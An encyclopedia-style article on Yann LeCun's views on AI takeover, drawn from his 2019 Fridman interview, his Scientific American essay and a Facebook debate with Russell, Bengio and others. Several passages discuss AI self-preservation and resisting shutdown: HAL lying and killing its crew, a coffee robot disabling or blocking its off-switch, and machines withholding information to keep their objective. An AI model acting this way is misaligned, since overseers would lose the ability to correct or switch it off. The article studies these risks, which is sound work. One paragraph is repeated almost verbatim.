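# Yann LeCun on AI takeover and value alignment: Lex Fridman Podcast #36 (2019) and the replies

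## What LeCun said in the interview

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which large networks of simple units learn from data by adjusting the connections between them. According to Meta's profile page *Yann LeCun*, he earned a doctorate in Paris in 1987, joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey in 1988, became a professor at New York University in 2003, and joined Facebook in December 2013. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike Bengio and Hinton, he rejects the warnings that AI may take control of the world from people.

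Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long conversations with researchers, interviewed LeCun in 2019, when LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist. The show, now the Lex Fridman Podcast, was then called the Artificial Intelligence podcast. Its page for the episode, *Yann LeCun*, lists the topics as deep learning, convolutional networks and self-supervised learning, and does not mention danger. Metacast's *Yann LeCun* (2019) gives the release date as 31 August 2019 and the length as an hour and 16 minutes.

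An objective function is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to maximise or, if it measures a cost, minimise. A delivery robot, for example, might minimise travel time. Value misalignment is a gap between the objective a system pursues and what people want from it. If the robot's only objective is to minimise travel time, nothing in that objective would make it slow down for a pedestrian. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity against its will. A system can be badly misaligned without controlling anybody, but most arguments that a takeover could happen start from misalignment.

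### The opening exchange

Fridman's first question, at 1:11 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, is about HAL 9000, the shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew because they might interfere with the mission. He asks whether HAL was flawed, or even evil, or did the right thing. LeCun answers "Neither" and calls HAL a case of value misalignment, in which a machine pursues its objective without constraints such as a rule against killing people.

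LeCun then says that people already know how to design objective functions, because lawmakers have done it for millennia by writing legal codes that set out what people may not do and the penalties for doing it. He expects the science of lawmaking and computer science to come together, and adds that people must be free to break a rule when it obviously should not apply.

At 4:48 Fridman asks LeCun how he would improve on HAL. LeCun says he would not ask the machine to keep secrets and tell lies, which he thinks is what broke HAL. A minute later he suggests that designers hardwire some equivalent of the Hippocratic oath into autonomous machines. He wants only "some level of limits", not Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he considers impractical.

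At about 6:30, LeCun then says these questions are not "really worth asking today" because nobody has the technology. He says the machines of 2019 are specialised, each trained to do one thing, and that asking how to design the objective of a fully autonomous intelligent system is "a little too abstract" until somebody has an idea of how to design such a system. Fridman defends the question as a thought experiment that helps people understand their own ethical codes, and sees similar questions in self-driving cars. LeCun replies "Yeah", and they change the subject at 7:42.

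Those six and a half minutes contain nearly everything in the recording about alignment. The conversation then covers the surprising success of very large networks, whether networks can reason (10:49), cause and effect (21:13), and the 1990s, when most researchers gave up on neural networks (24:23). LeCun's attack on the term "artificial general intelligence" begins at 38:24. From about the 45th minute he explains self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict hidden parts of its own input. After discussing self-driving cars, he describes what a human-level machine would need. Misaligned objectives come up again briefly at 1:08:19, as one of three ways such a machine could be stupid. The last minutes cover Sophia, a humanoid robot whose publicity LeCun dislikes, then emotions, and finally what he would ask the first human-level machine, which is what causes the wind.

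Two machine-made transcripts of the episode circulate, and both garble names and technical terms. One has "hypocrite oath" for "Hippocratic oath". Most of the errors are harmless, but the transcripts differ in the passage on whether alignment is worth discussing yet. In one, LeCun calls present systems "semi-intelligent machines", while the other has "Some are intelligent machines". The audio is a safer source for quoting him on that point.

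### The essay and the thread that followed

LeCun never discusses a takeover by name in the interview. He does not argue that machines would lack a drive to survive or dominate, and neither he nor Fridman brings up switching a machine off. LeCun also does not compare machines with corporations. He talks about companies only as patent owners, employers of researchers, or start-ups that promise more than they have.

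LeCun openly dismissed the fear of AI takeover 26 days later, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. The essay claims that people "dramatically overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover", because intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate things. HAL appears in both the essay and the interview, which may be one reason why people confuse the two, but they differ in tone and substance. In the interview, LeCun comes across as granting that a powerful machine without constraints would do damage, but postponing the problem. The essay treats the fear itself as a misunderstanding. A person can hold both views, but LeCun expresses only the first in the interview.

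LeCun shared the essay on Facebook when it came out, and commenters argued about it. One of them, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, made the same objection in mathematical form. Bengio asked LeCun to respond to Russell and then summarised each side. Zador, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah and Yuri Barzov also joined in. The corporation comparison comes from this thread. Russell gave fossil-fuel companies as an example of a fixed objective doing harm, and LeCun replied that laws correct misalignment even in corporations and governments, though he conceded that they occasionally fail.

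Ben Pace copied the exchange "for posterity" to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Without his copy, the exchange would be hard to find today. He improved the formatting, fixed some typos and offered to make edits if anyone quoted asked for them. The earliest post that links to the copy is dated 10 October 2019, two weeks after the essay.

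### Convolutional networks and the patents

LeCun's reputation in 2019 rested mainly on the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filter across a whole image. A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a grid of 1,024 brightness values. A unit connected to the entire image needs 1,024 adjustable weights, one per pixel. A convolutional filter that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels needs only 25. It multiplies each value in the patch by a weight and adds up the results. The sum is high where the patch contains the pattern the filter detects, such as a short vertical stroke. The filter then moves one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same 25 weights.

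A 5-by-5 patch fits into the image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so 25 weights yield 784 outputs. Ordinary units, each with its own weight for every pixel, would need 784 × 1,024 weights, or about 800,000, to produce the same number of outputs. Further layers of filters look for patterns among the outputs of earlier ones, and "pooling" layers merge neighbouring outputs so that a small shift of the image makes little difference. Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody writes them by hand. It uses backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error.

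The saving comes from assuming that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of an image is worth detecting in the others. Handwriting fits these assumptions well. The encyclopedia article *LeNet* describes a series of such networks that the group around LeCun at Bell Laboratories designed between 1988 and 1998 to read small images of handwritten digits and letters.

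Starting at 29:20, LeCun describes AT&T's two patents on the technique, which he dates loosely to 1989 and 1990. The first covered an early version without separate pooling layers, in which the filter moved several pixels at a time instead of one. The second covered networks with separate pooling layers and training by backpropagation. Patents then lasted 17 years. Meanwhile, an AT&T engineering group that worked with LeCun's built cheque readers around the networks. The readers went into cash machines in 1994 and large back-office machines in 1995, and NCR, then an AT&T subsidiary, sold them.

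When AT&T broke itself up in 1996, its lawyers divided the patents among the successor companies. They gave the convolutional patent to NCR because NCR had the products, but according to LeCun nobody there had any idea what a convolutional network was. He had moved on to other work. When he returned to convolutional networks around 2002, he was using a technique that belonged to NCR, and he spent the next five years "crossing my finger", as the transcripts have it, that the company would not notice. It never did, and the patents expired in 2007. He tells Fridman that he never strongly believed in patents of this kind and does not believe in them now.

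### Whether human intelligence is general

Nine minutes after discussing patents, LeCun uses the locality assumption again in an argument about people. He dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because it implies that human intelligence is general, while he thinks human intelligence is "very, very specialized". He supports this with what he calls a quasi-mathematical demonstration.

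LeCun describes a thought experiment about the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from each eye. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the visual cortex receives a million bits. He imagines cutting the nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres at random, but always in the same way. No information is lost, since anyone who knew the shuffle could undo it. Yet LeCun is certain that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. He says the cortex resembles a convolutional network in that its neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. After the shuffle, signals from two adjacent points in the world arrive in distant parts of the cortex that are not connected to each other.

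He then counts the possible tasks in which the brain must decide whether a given pattern of bits is one it should recognise. Each such task is a Boolean function, which assigns yes or no to every possible input. With n binary inputs there are 2^n possible patterns, and since each can independently get a yes or a no, there are 2^(2^n) functions. For n = 2, the patterns are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and there are 2^4 = 16 ways to label them. For n = 3 there are 256, and for n = 5 more than four billion.

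For a million inputs, the formula gives 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. The transcripts of the interview have 2^(1,000,000), which is the number of input patterns, not functions. Either LeCun left out an exponent or the transcription software did. He gave the double exponent when he restated the argument in December 2025.

The correction makes his case stronger. The number 2^1,000,000 has 301,030 digits. A brain with 10^16 bits of adjustable storage, a generous estimate, can be in at most 2^(10^16) different states, so it can compute at most that many functions, out of roughly 2^(10^301,030). LeCun calls the share a tiny sliver, which if anything overstates it.

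Fridman grants that this is an argument against the word "general", but the brain still strikes him as impressively good at adjusting to things. LeCun replies that people feel general only because they cannot imagine the tasks beyond them. He compares this to the way a physicist describes a gas by a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, and treats everything unknown about the individual molecules as entropy, or heat. He says there might be strong structure in how the molecules move that humans are not wired to perceive.

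The counting is correct, but it proves much more than LeCun needs. Nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of yeses and noes that nobody would want computed, and every physical device, including any future AI, can also compute only a tiny fraction of them. The shuffled nerve argument has a different weakness, which is that it concerns one organ of perception, and people routinely get around the limits of their organs by reasoning and using instruments. Someone who knew the shuffle could slowly work out the original picture with a pencil, without help from the visual cortex's wiring.

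Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a similar objection six years later. LeCun had said on another podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that Hassabis publicly called this "just plain incorrect" and said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it encounters. But he considers a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models are approximate versions of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation.

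LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun used it as an example of how narrow human intelligence is, saying people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess, along with science and the 747.

LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Universal intelligence, in their usage, means acting intelligently in every computable environment, while general intelligence, in Hassabis's usage, means being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which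 they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

By this point the dispute is mostly about whether to take a brain's limited resources into account when judging if it is general. LeCun does, and by that standard nothing physical is general. Hassabis asks what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, but an old laptop with a suitable learning program and endless disks would probably pass that test.

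Neither answer has much bearing on takeover. To take control from people, an AI system would need to beat them at a fairly short list of things, such as planning, persuasion, writing software and running organisations. It could do that while being as specialised as they are, and without being able to compute most Boolean functions of a million bits. Goldfeder and colleagues propose, as the field's new goal, a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Someone worried about AGI could make the same argument about that system. If people have large blind spots, as LeCun insists, that is little comfort, since a machine might be competent in exactly those areas.

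LeCun does not base his confidence about takeover on this argument. In the December 2025 podcast, The Decoder reports, he called being intelligent and wanting to dominate "two different things". He uses specialisation to argue for safety only in the Facebook thread, where he claims that a machine built solely to neutralise a rogue one would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Counting Boolean functions cannot support that claim, because it is about contests between machines.

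## HAL 9000 and the comparison of alignment with law

In the film, HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on a voyage to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna and appears to be mistaken. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL cannot hear them, and discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is working outside the ship, locks Bowman out and cuts off the hibernating astronauts' life support. Shmoop's *2001* quotes HAL telling Bowman that it knew of the plan to disconnect it and could not allow that, and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by removing its modules one at a time.

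On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun first attributed HAL's attack on the crew to the lack of a constraint against killing, then to secrecy. He said that one part of HAL's memory contained information about a discovery on the Moon that another part lacked, and that HAL was supposed to tell nobody. A month later, in Scientific American, he and Zador gave a third explanation, that HAL turns on the crew "in an act of self-preservation". They used HAL's story as an example of the kind that has misled people about AI.

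Arthur C. Clarke, who created HAL with the film's director, Stanley Kubrick, explained the breakdown in his 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*. In a secret memo, the space official Heywood Floyd writes that the president had ordered complete secrecy about the object on the Moon. The planners told Bowman and Poole nothing about it, since the two men only had to get the ship to Jupiter. HAL had to be able to finish the mission alone if the crew died, so it was told everything and forbidden to tell the two men. But HAL's designers had built it to process information "without distortion or concealment". Unable to meet both demands, HAL became paranoid about the people monitoring it from Earth and invented the antenna fault as a first step towards breaking radio contact with them. The lie made its condition worse and brought it into conflict with the crew. Floyd admits he can only guess at the last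 step, in which HAL decided that killing the crew was the way out.

The 1968 novel gives a similar account. According to the study guide LitCharts, the strain of hiding the truth led HAL into errors, but HAL might have endured if it had not faced disconnection, which to HAL meant death.

These explanations are compatible. The secrecy order caused the errors, the errors made the crew consider disconnection, HAL defended itself, and nothing in its objective ruled out killing people to do so. But the explanations suggest different lessons. LeCun's first explanation is that HAL had too few restrictions, while in Clarke's version the trouble starts when officials add a restriction to a machine that had been working well. The film also leaves open whether HAL protects itself for its own sake or because the mission needs it. If the mission is the reason, staying switched on is an instrumental goal,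 one an agent pursues only because it helps with another goal, as in Russell's example of a robot that cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. HAL helps show which kind of failure each writer has in mind, though a film is not evidence about how real machines will behave.

### An oath for machines

LeCun's two remedies, no secrets from the crew and a hardwired equivalent of the Hippocratic oath, address different faults. Clarke's HAL would have had no conflict to resolve if it had not been ordered to keep a secret. The oath alone might not have stopped HAL from lying about the antenna and cutting off contact with Earth, but it would have stopped HAL from killing the crew. The first remedy is a rule for the people in charge, and Clarke did not expect them to follow it. At the end of his memo, Floyd reveals that he has arranged a last-resort means of controlling HAL without telling HAL's creator,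 Dr Chandra.

LeCun did not tell Fridman why he considers Asimov's laws impractical. The First Law, which he and Zador quote without criticism in their essay, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A machine that followed the second half literally would have to interfere in almost everything people do. An oath could require less, but the machine would still have to recognise harm. Doctors can follow a short oath because they already understand its words.

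That obstacle has since become smaller. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that legal scholars used to imagine engineers translating a small, fixed set of rules into computer code. Today's AI models can read laws in ordinary language, reason about them with some reliability, and look up statutes and cases as these change. An engineer could now give a machine LeCun's oath in plain English, but the machine might not keep it. HAL understood English and still killed members of its crew.

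### The argument from law

LeCun's argument has four premises:

1. A machine that pursues an objective without constraints, and has the power to act, will do damage on the way.
2. People would do harm too if laws and education did not restrain them.
3. A legal code is an objective function, because it tells people what they may and may not do and what they will pay if they break the rules.
4. People have been writing legal codes for millennia, so they know how to design objective functions.

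He concludes that designing objectives for machines continues old work. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he extends the argument to corporations and governments, which he calls superhuman and superintelligent entities. He adds that machines will be "much, much easier" to control than people or organisations, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

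LeCun shares the first premise with people who worry about takeover. The third is loose, since a criminal code penalizes some ways of getting what people want but does not tell them what to want. In the thread, he says more carefully that laws add "extrinsic" terms to people's objective functions, which give them instrumental goals, such as not stealing, to avoid punishment. That version is accurate enough to express in numbers.

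Suppose an offence carries a fine of 500 and brings a gain of 100, which the offender keeps even if caught. An offender who cares only about the average result compares the gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If that chance is 0.3, the expected fine is 0.3 × 500 = 150, and the offender loses 50 on average. If it is 0.1, the expected fine is 50, and the offender gains 50 on average. The offender breaks even at 0.2. Lawmakers can raise the fine to make up for poor detection, but it has to exceed 1,000 at a chance of 0.1 and 10,000 at a chance of 0.01, which the offender may be unable to pay.

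A more capable agent may be less likely to be caught, because it can hide its tracks better or choose offences that are hard to prove. It may also find a legal act that does the same harm, for which the expected fine is zero. So a penalty that deters an ordinary offender may not deter a very clever one, even if both want the same thing.

LeCun's point about editing is a good answer to this problem. Engineers can add a safeguard term, which penalises harm, to the machine's objective function. If the term subtracts 500 for the harm itself, the harmful act scores 100 − 500 = −400, whatever the chance of detection.

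A fine works only if an enforcer can detect the offence, prove who did it and collect the money, and if the offender minds paying. A safeguard term works only if the designer has thought of the harm in advance and the machine can measure it. If the machine measures harm by counting complaints, it can improve its score by preventing complaints, so the safeguard, like the fine, then depends on whether the harm is detected.

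Engineers also need an objective that they can reach and change. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio notes that engineers do not directly design the behaviour of deep learning systems, only how they learn, and that what these systems learn is complex and opaque. LeCun proposes giving autonomous machines an objective with a trainable part, so that their handlers can teach them to behave without reprogramming them. The machine must also allow the change. In Clarke's sequel, Chandra erases all of HAL's memories from the moment the trouble began. He can do this because Bowman has already risked his life to disconnect HAL.

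### Gaps in contracts and laws

In his fourth premise, LeCun conflates long practice at designing rules with success at it. People have designed rules for millennia, but they have also kept amending them. Sixteen months before the interview, a computer scientist and a legal scholar had compared alignment with a part of law and reached a less optimistic conclusion than his.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts with the contract between someone who wants a job done and the person who does it. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that this is usually impossible, because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not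 specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Objectives for machines have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by circling among the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a wrong reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", whereas LeCun holds that only a foolish designer leaves out the safeguards.

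Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded for moving boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, since nothing in its reward concerns vases. A human porter whose contract also omits vases would walk around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Lawyers call her unwritten duty to avoid the vase an implied term.

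The designer could add a penalty for broken vases. But if the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can consult the norms around them, as the porter does.

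This bears on LeCun's remark to Fridman that people must be free to break a rule when it obviously should not apply. That standard mostly works among people because they share an upbringing and can go to a judge when they disagree. LeCun mentions education in the interview and the desire for social acceptance in the thread, so he knows that written law is only part of what restrains people. But this means the millennia of experience with law come mostly from governing subjects who can fill in gaps in the rules for themselves.

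Adding terms to an objective one at a time can also make things worse. Economists have shown that a strong reward for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where speed is easy to reward and making room for other drivers is not. A designer may have to weaken the reward for speed to get the car to cooperate with other drivers at all.

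They do see one large difference in LeCun's favour. A human worker already has her own interests, while a machine in principle gets its goal from its designer. But if the goal is slightly wrong and the machine is already running, the designer's interests and the machine's diverge. A capable machine that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to keep the old one.

In his 2024 essay, Bengio answers people who think existing laws will be enough by discussing loopholes. He imagines an AI system with a main goal G and a safety specification S, probably written in ordinary language. If the system can achieve G while respecting every reasonable interpretation of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and will probably find an interpretation that fits the letter of S but defeats its purpose. Companies' lawyers already do this with laws,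 and legislators close the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to close loopholes found by a system smarter than the best legal team.

His argument assumes that the system treats S as an obstacle. A system that cared about the purpose of S would have no reason to look for loopholes in it, just as most people do not search the criminal code for legal ways to hurt their neighbours. Whether his argument applies therefore depends largely on whether training can make a system care about that purpose, and the history of lawmaking is not enough to show whether it can.

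### Corporations and governments

LeCun's best evidence that people can control something more powerful than themselves is that they already control corporations and governments. Yet in the Facebook thread he calls the occasional failures of that control a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI. That is a reasonable view of priorities, but if occasional failures of the existing method already threaten humanity's existence, the method is a poor reason for confidence that people can control AI.

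When Russell listed profit maximisation in fossil-fuel companies among the misaligned objectives that people already create, LeCun answered that such problems belong to law, economics, policy and ethics and "have nothing to do with AI per se". This is an odd reply, because his own case relies on the similarity between governing organisations and governing machines. That similarity would make law's failures evidence about AI as well as its successes.

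LeCun answered that such problems belong to law, economics, policy and ethics and "have nothing to do with AI per se". This is an odd reply, because his own case relies on the similarity between governing organisations and governing machines, so the failures of law should count as evidence about AI if its successes do.

Bengio raised the related worry that very powerful corporations often act legally but immorally. He suggested fining companies for harming the common good even when they break no explicit law, and preventing any person, company or AI system from gaining too much power. Such fines would close loopholes, but companies could no longer tell in advance exactly what the law forbids.

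Russell's comparison also has limits, because real companies do not pursue profit as single-mindedly as his machines pursue coffee. Google's photo software once tagged Black people as gorillas. Russell uses this case, as do Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who observe that the company had reasons to care about the offence because of its staff's ethics and the reactions of customers and advertisers. Those reasons were not part of the software's objective, which Russell describes as minimising total error. That objective does not distinguish an insulting mistake from a harmless one.

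O'Keefe and colleagues show that, besides penalizing offences, the law relies heavily on people inside companies to prevent them. In the United States, founders can set up a corporation only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve one that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors violate their duties if they intentionally make the company act illegally, and they must also watch for violations by others. Regulators can ban some offenders from running companies. O'Keefe and colleagues call this law-following by design, and they want something similar for AI agents in high-stakes settings. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse illegal orders, as the law already expects of human agents.

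Their proposal is close to LeCun's hardwired oath, with existing law supplying much of the content. But they do not expect AI agents to follow the law by default, and they are especially worried about governments using them. Officials can refuse unlawful orders, while AI agents without a built-in respect for law might be much more willing to carry them out. LeCun cites governments as proof that law can restrain superhuman entities, but part of that restraint comes from the people who staff them, and replacing those people with AI could remove it.

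*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the idea of giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. In August 2025, more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met for three days to work on law-following AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their discussions without presenting them as a consensus.

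The wider field is now called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates the task of specifying how AI systems should behave from the task of getting them to behave that way. Law has a great deal to offer on the first task. On the second, lawmakers' experience is with people and organisations, and LeCun's case for machines depends on his separate claim about editing their objectives. LeCun correctly expected lawmaking and computer science to come together, but the scholars combining them mostly treat alignment as unfinished work.

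### Facebook's clicks and the time to correct mistakes

Russell's other example involved social media, the business of LeCun's employer, Facebook. Social media companies had built systems to choose the posts that would get the most clicks. In 2018 Russell had told Fridman that such a system can raise its score by changing its users, pushing them towards extremes where their clicks are easier to predict. He inferred this from the system's objective rather than from measurements of users.

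LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. Russell thought this proved his point. Facebook's platform was not very smart but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its makers had still given it the wrong objective. He assumed that it was still optimising some fixed objective inside a company that maximises profit, so that outsiders could not switch it off.

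LeCun found the story unremarkable because every society works with imperfect incentives and corrects them when bad effects appear. He suggested that he and Russell could agree that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to change, and people must change them whenever harm emerges. He said they disagreed about the risk that somebody would accidentally build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with a bad objective that nobody could modify.

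That is a fair description of where they differ, and the Facebook case partly supports each side. It shows that capable engineers do deploy bad objectives at enormous scale, which makes LeCun's talk of stupidity look misplaced. It also shows that engineers can replace those objectives. But the conditions were favourable, because the harm left the company able to respond and the ranking system did not resist the change to its objective. The company also had a business reason to act, since research suggested, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention, that maximising short-term clicks could damage users' long-term engagement. Fossil-fuel companies are a harder test because correction costs them money.

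LeCun's other examples of learning from mistakes are early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. In each case an accident killed a limited number of people, and engineers improved the next model. Russell added that some harms are hard to correct because they are hard to measure. Governments can measure pollution and charge for it, but they have no good way to price the manipulation of people's beliefs and preferences. He preferred systems that leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them.

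Bengio asked what would happen if AI systems became clever enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives. He compared these systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples, such as photographs, from fakes produced by another part of the network, the generator. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stays fixed while the generator learns to fool it, the generator ends up producing the same thing over and over. A system trained to judge good behaviour could have the same weakness, and people would then need to keep correcting the judge as well.

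In his last comment in the thread, Bengio wrote that bad laws and wrong objectives did limited, local harm when the agents were individual people. As organisations and machines become more powerful, he argued, they can cheat more easily and each mistake does more damage, possibly enough to threaten the whole of society, with little time or warning to react. Ben Pace's copy of the exchange ends there, without a reply from LeCun.

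## Whether a goal gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off

LeCun and Zador see no reason why a machine would stop people from correcting it or switching it off. They argue in Scientific American that natural selection hardwired the will to survive into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. They say intelligence is a separate adaptation, like horns or claws, that helps an animal get what it already wants. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate others and reproduce, so people tend to confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. AI systems did not evolve, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

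The essay's evidence comes from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

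The elephants are decent evidence that a clever creature need not want to dominate, but weak evidence that it need not want to survive, since a female elephant still flees from hunters. Today's language models also learn from text written by people, who evolved a drive to survive, so the models could pick up self-preserving habits by imitation.

### The coffee robot

Russell replies in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that a goal is enough to give a machine a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no instincts. He imagines a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off on the way, and a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interruption.

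Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee, and the person switches the robot off before it can do so with probability q = 0.01. If the robot leaves the person alone, its average score is 1 − q = 0.99. If it disables the person first, it always delivers the coffee and scores 1, so its only reason to disable the person is the extra 0.01.

LeCun's remedy is a safeguard term. If the designer subtracts c for harming the person, disabling them scores 1 − c, which is more than 0.99 only if c is less than q. A penalty of 0.02 is enough to prevent this, and a sensible designer would set it far higher. LeCun also says that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He is right in this example, because staying on is worth only a hundredth as much as getting the coffee.

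Suppose the robot can also block the switch without hurting anybody. The safeguard term does not cover this, so blocking carries no penalty and scores 1, against 0.99 for leaving the switch alone. The robot therefore blocks the switch, because even a small advantage is enough when no penalty offsets it. The designer can add a penalty for blocking, but the robot might then send the person on an errand, which that penalty does not cover.

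Richard Mallah objected in the thread that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. Russell saw no hope of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to build. But a car has no objective it could achieve better by disabling its brakes.

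Zador doubted that attacking people would ever be the best plan, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He is right about a weak robot, which does better to risk being switched off if an attack would get it destroyed more than one time in a hundred. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off.

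### LeCun's five answers

LeCun thinks Russell's argument matters only in a fantasy world where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He gave five answers to the argument, and safety researchers already work on some version of each.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. That is true of tasks with a clear end, and limiting AI to such tasks is one research approach. It does not help with Elliot Olds's example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which can always make more.
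2. Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. As the blocked switch shows, a designer can include sensible terms and still leave a gap.
3. Only somebody incompetent would leave out a way to add terms later. But, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn, a capable machine may try to keep the objective it already has. Researchers call a machine that accepts correction "corrigible", and how to build one is an open problem.
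4. Physics limits every machine, and its size and needs expose it to attack, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent human. This is reassuring about a computer in one isolated building. It is less so about software running in many data centres, and people are vulnerable to simple attacks too.
5. A specialised second machine could neutralise the first. Russell called a related suggestion of Zador's terrifying and joked that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took him to mean that the defenders would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun replied that they would be like police with authority only over AI systems, but somebody would still have to give them an objective that keeps them to that role.

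Bengio thought the dispute depended on whether people can handle value misalignment. He was not sure that they can, though it seemed reasonable to him to think they will be able to in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with, for example, a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. With eight billion people alive, the remaining 0.1% chance of losing everyone amounts to eight million deaths on average.

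Bengio also worried that somebody greedy for power might release a dangerous system on purpose, a risk that better safeguards would not remove. The system would not have to be superintelligent.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which he co-wrote, describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

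Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off scores 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows whether the plan is good will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so waiting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because waiting scores highest, since the person would stop a bad plan.

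The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence that the plan is good, acting scores 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting scores only 8.9, so the robot does better by bypassing her. At the same error rate, the unsure robot would still score 5 by waiting and 2 by acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

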